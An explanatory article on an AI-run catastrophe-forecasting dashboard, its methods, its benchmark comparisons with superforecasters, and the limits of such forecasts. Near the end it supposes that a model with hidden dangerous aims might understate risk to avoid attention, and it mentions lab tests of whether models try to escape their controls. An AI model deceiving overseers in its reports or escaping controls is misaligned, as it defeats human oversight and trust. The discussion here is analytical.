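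## The Automated AI Risk Outlook, catastrophe forecasts by AI models

AI models will forecast catastrophes without a fee, a prize or a counterparty. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of weekly disaster forecasts by four models. The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on questions that resolve within months, but that is weak evidence about the accuracy of their forecasts for 2050.

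### How the dashboard works

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, and allows only one model per family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two forecasts.

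A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The models forecast catastrophes from any cause and those in which AI is the proximate cause, over periods from six months to the rest of the century. They also forecast human disempowerment and smaller harms, such as epidemics and cyberattacks. A smaller harm can reach a given level of severity through deaths, illness or economic damage. The institute treats $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death.

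The table compares the launch forecasts, made on 10 September, with the answers that experts on the institute's human panel gave to similar questions in May and June.

| Catastrophe by | Caused by AI: models | Caused by AI: experts | Any cause: models | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
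| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' figures imply a risk from AI of 0.01% over the first year, about 0.14% a year from then until 2030, and 0.28% a year in the 2030s and 2040s. After 2050 the yearly risk halves.

For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median was 6%, the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. With only four models, replacing one can change the median a lot. If both middle forecasts were 6% and one were replaced by a new model's forecast of 1.5%, the median would fall to 3.75%.

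In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) reports a lower chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, under 5%, apparently from a reading later in September. The figure for any cause was still 8.5%. The drop could reflect news, a change of model or chance variation between runs.

AIRO also links risk to AI capabilities. Each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks if the score is above or below its median forecast. At launch, the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The human experts' forecasts differed by a factor of twelve between slow and rapid progress, but those scenarios run to 2030 and are much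 further apart.

Anyone will be able to check the forecast of 176 in March 2027, but probably not the factor of 1.42. The factor also doesn't measure how much risk a slowdown would remove, because a high score might be a sign of another danger, such as a race between laboratories. Alexander, who discussed the open problems with the institute in November, puts conditional forecasts first among the abilities AI forecasters have yet to prove.

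### Forecasts without fees

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking a commercial AI forecaster whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% probability. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

If each of AIRO's four models also cost $8 per question, asking one question every week for a year would cost about $1,700, while asking the human panel once costs at least $12,000 in fees. The institute can therefore ask about many more dates and levels of harm, and repeat every question the following week. It could also ask the same question in fifty different wordings, which would exhaust a human panel.

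AI forecasters must still be rewarded for accuracy, but during training rather than for each forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model on questions with known answers, which raised its score on past questions from 38.6 to 45.8. Like a cash prize, this method requires known outcomes, so nobody can use it to train a model on questions about extinction.

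Habits that win forecasting tournaments may do harm on questions about unlikely catastrophes. In a 2025 tournament for AI systems, 38% of the winners set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts, and those who did tended to score better than the other winners. These limits protect a system from an occasional disastrous error. But a minimum of 1% would have more than doubled AIRO's forecast for 2030 and multiplied its one-year forecast by a hundred.

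### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

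Each round of ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, has 500 questions. Half come from databases of figures such as share prices, and half from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The events haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Most earlier claims of parity relied on past questions, whose answers can leak through training data or search results, and *AI forecasting in 2026* questions those claims for that reason.

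Humans and models answered different questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. For questions from forecasting sites, the adjusted score *B* is the forecaster's Brier score, minus the market price's Brier score on the same questions, plus the market's average over all questions. The published index is

100 × (1 − √*B*),

which turns the 0.25 earned by always answering 50% into an index of 50. The superforecasters scored 0.083 where the market scored 0.100, and the market's overall average was 0.077. Their *B* is therefore about 0.060 and their index 75.6. The top AI system, built by the company Cassi, had 76.6 in August 2026, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*. That one-point lead is worth about 0.005 of Brier score, far less than the margin of error. On all questions together, the institute's test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi,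 so the results are quite compatible with a tie.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. Many of the questions also suit machines because their answers can be estimated from sports or climate records. Good Judgment had earlier relayed a superforecaster's complaint that if enough AI systems try, one will eventually pass by luck. The institute concedes that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

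Good Judgment also objects that models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus calculates that submitting the price unchanged would earn an index of about 71. The benchmark's own basic models scored 68 with the price and only 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. Cassi and the superforecasters were the only two of 527 entries to show reasonable evidence of improving on the price.

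This matters for AIRO because no market reliably prices catastrophes. The basic models had no access to news, but AIRO's models can search the web, so they should do better than 51.5 suggests.

Metaculus provides better evidence of parity because its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems each season. A score below zero means a team of the best AI systems did worse than the professionals.

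| Season | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the last gap is statistically negligible, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. A team of all 274 systems did much worse, at −12.08, so only the best systems match the professionals. AIRO uses leading general models, which Alexander estimated in November were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

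### Why this doesn't validate the catastrophe forecasts

A benchmark of a few hundred questions can hardly test a forecast of 0.47%. To learn whether events that a model rates at 0.5% happen 0.5% or 1% of the time, a researcher would need about 2,000 separate questions, which would yield about 10 events at the lower rate and 20 at the higher. Forecasters also get no quick feedback on questions about the distant future. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) warns that good short-term forecasters learn to expect slow change, which may mislead them over decades. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress most, so matching superforecasters on AI questions is a modest achievement.

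Agreement between AI models is weak evidence that their forecasts are accurate. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did.

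Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing their training data, including published polls of experts. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging them is worth only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. Four models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for catastrophe forecasts, but AIRO's four launch models came from only two companies and could all read the same web pages.

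Those pages include forecasts by people. AIRO's models can look up the human panel's results, Metaculus's figures and perhaps last week's AIRO dashboard. The models' figure for 2050 was three times the panel's, so they did not simply copy it. Still, if AIRO and a human survey agree, readers should not count them as two separate pieces of evidence. The institute could measure how much published human forecasts affect the models by running each model with and without access to them, as ForecastBench does with market prices.

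The definition of catastrophe can greatly change a forecast. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At AIRO's exchange rate, $100 billion is equivalent to only about 45,000 deaths.

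Models may also be less sensitive to wording than they should be. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction. Kauk's models gave 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, close to AIRO's 12.3% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100. The two studies used different models and Kauk's question includes disempowerment, so both answers could be right. But people often quote 10%, and the models may be repeating that figure.

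Finally, the models are forecasting harm from systems like themselves. The developers who train them have a commercial interest in how dangerous AI appears and can influence what the models say about it. A model with hidden dangerous aims might also report a low risk to avoid attention, so a low figure would be poor evidence of safety. So far there is no sign that models systematically understate the risk. In Kauk's study, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, and more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher risk estimates.

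The Forecasting Research Institute argues that parity on ForecastBench gives "some basis" for thinking AI forecasting may now be state of the art, and it calls automated forecasts a supplement to human ones. It publishes each model's AIRO figures separately, so readers can see the disagreement behind the median. Human forecasts of extinction have no track record either, but AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms over the next six or twelve months can soon be checked against real outcomes. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from such harms, though he doubts that exchanging probabilities of doom is a good way to start a conversation about preventing it.

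### What is still worth paying people for

AI models have probably made it unnecessary to pay people to look up public information. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support his claim. Owners of such systems already make money from this research on the cash exchanges. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months and had since used up the easy profits. As AI systems compete away the profits from public information, more of the people who still make money on these exchanges will be insiders.

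A sponsor could pay people only for what they add to a model's forecast. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, the sponsor would use the model's forecast as the opening price. Suppose that forecast is 30%, the rule's liquidity parameter *b* is $1,000, and a specialist who believes the probability is 60% moves the price there. The specialist gains $693 if the event happens and loses $560 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of about $192. If nobody thinks they can improve on the model's forecast, nobody trades and the sponsor pays nothing. This method would suit questions about benchmarks or revenue, but it can't work for questions about extinction.

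For catastrophe questions, people can still be paid a fee to criticize the models' reasoning and to make their own forecasts before seeing the models' answers. Without those forecasts, researchers will find it increasingly hard to tell whether people and models agree independently.

The most valuable information may come from a laboratory's internal tests, such as whether a model has tried to escape its controls. A web search won't find those results, and panels and bets are unlikely to reveal them on catastrophe questions. A reward would have to pay people for disclosing the results, whatever happens afterwards.
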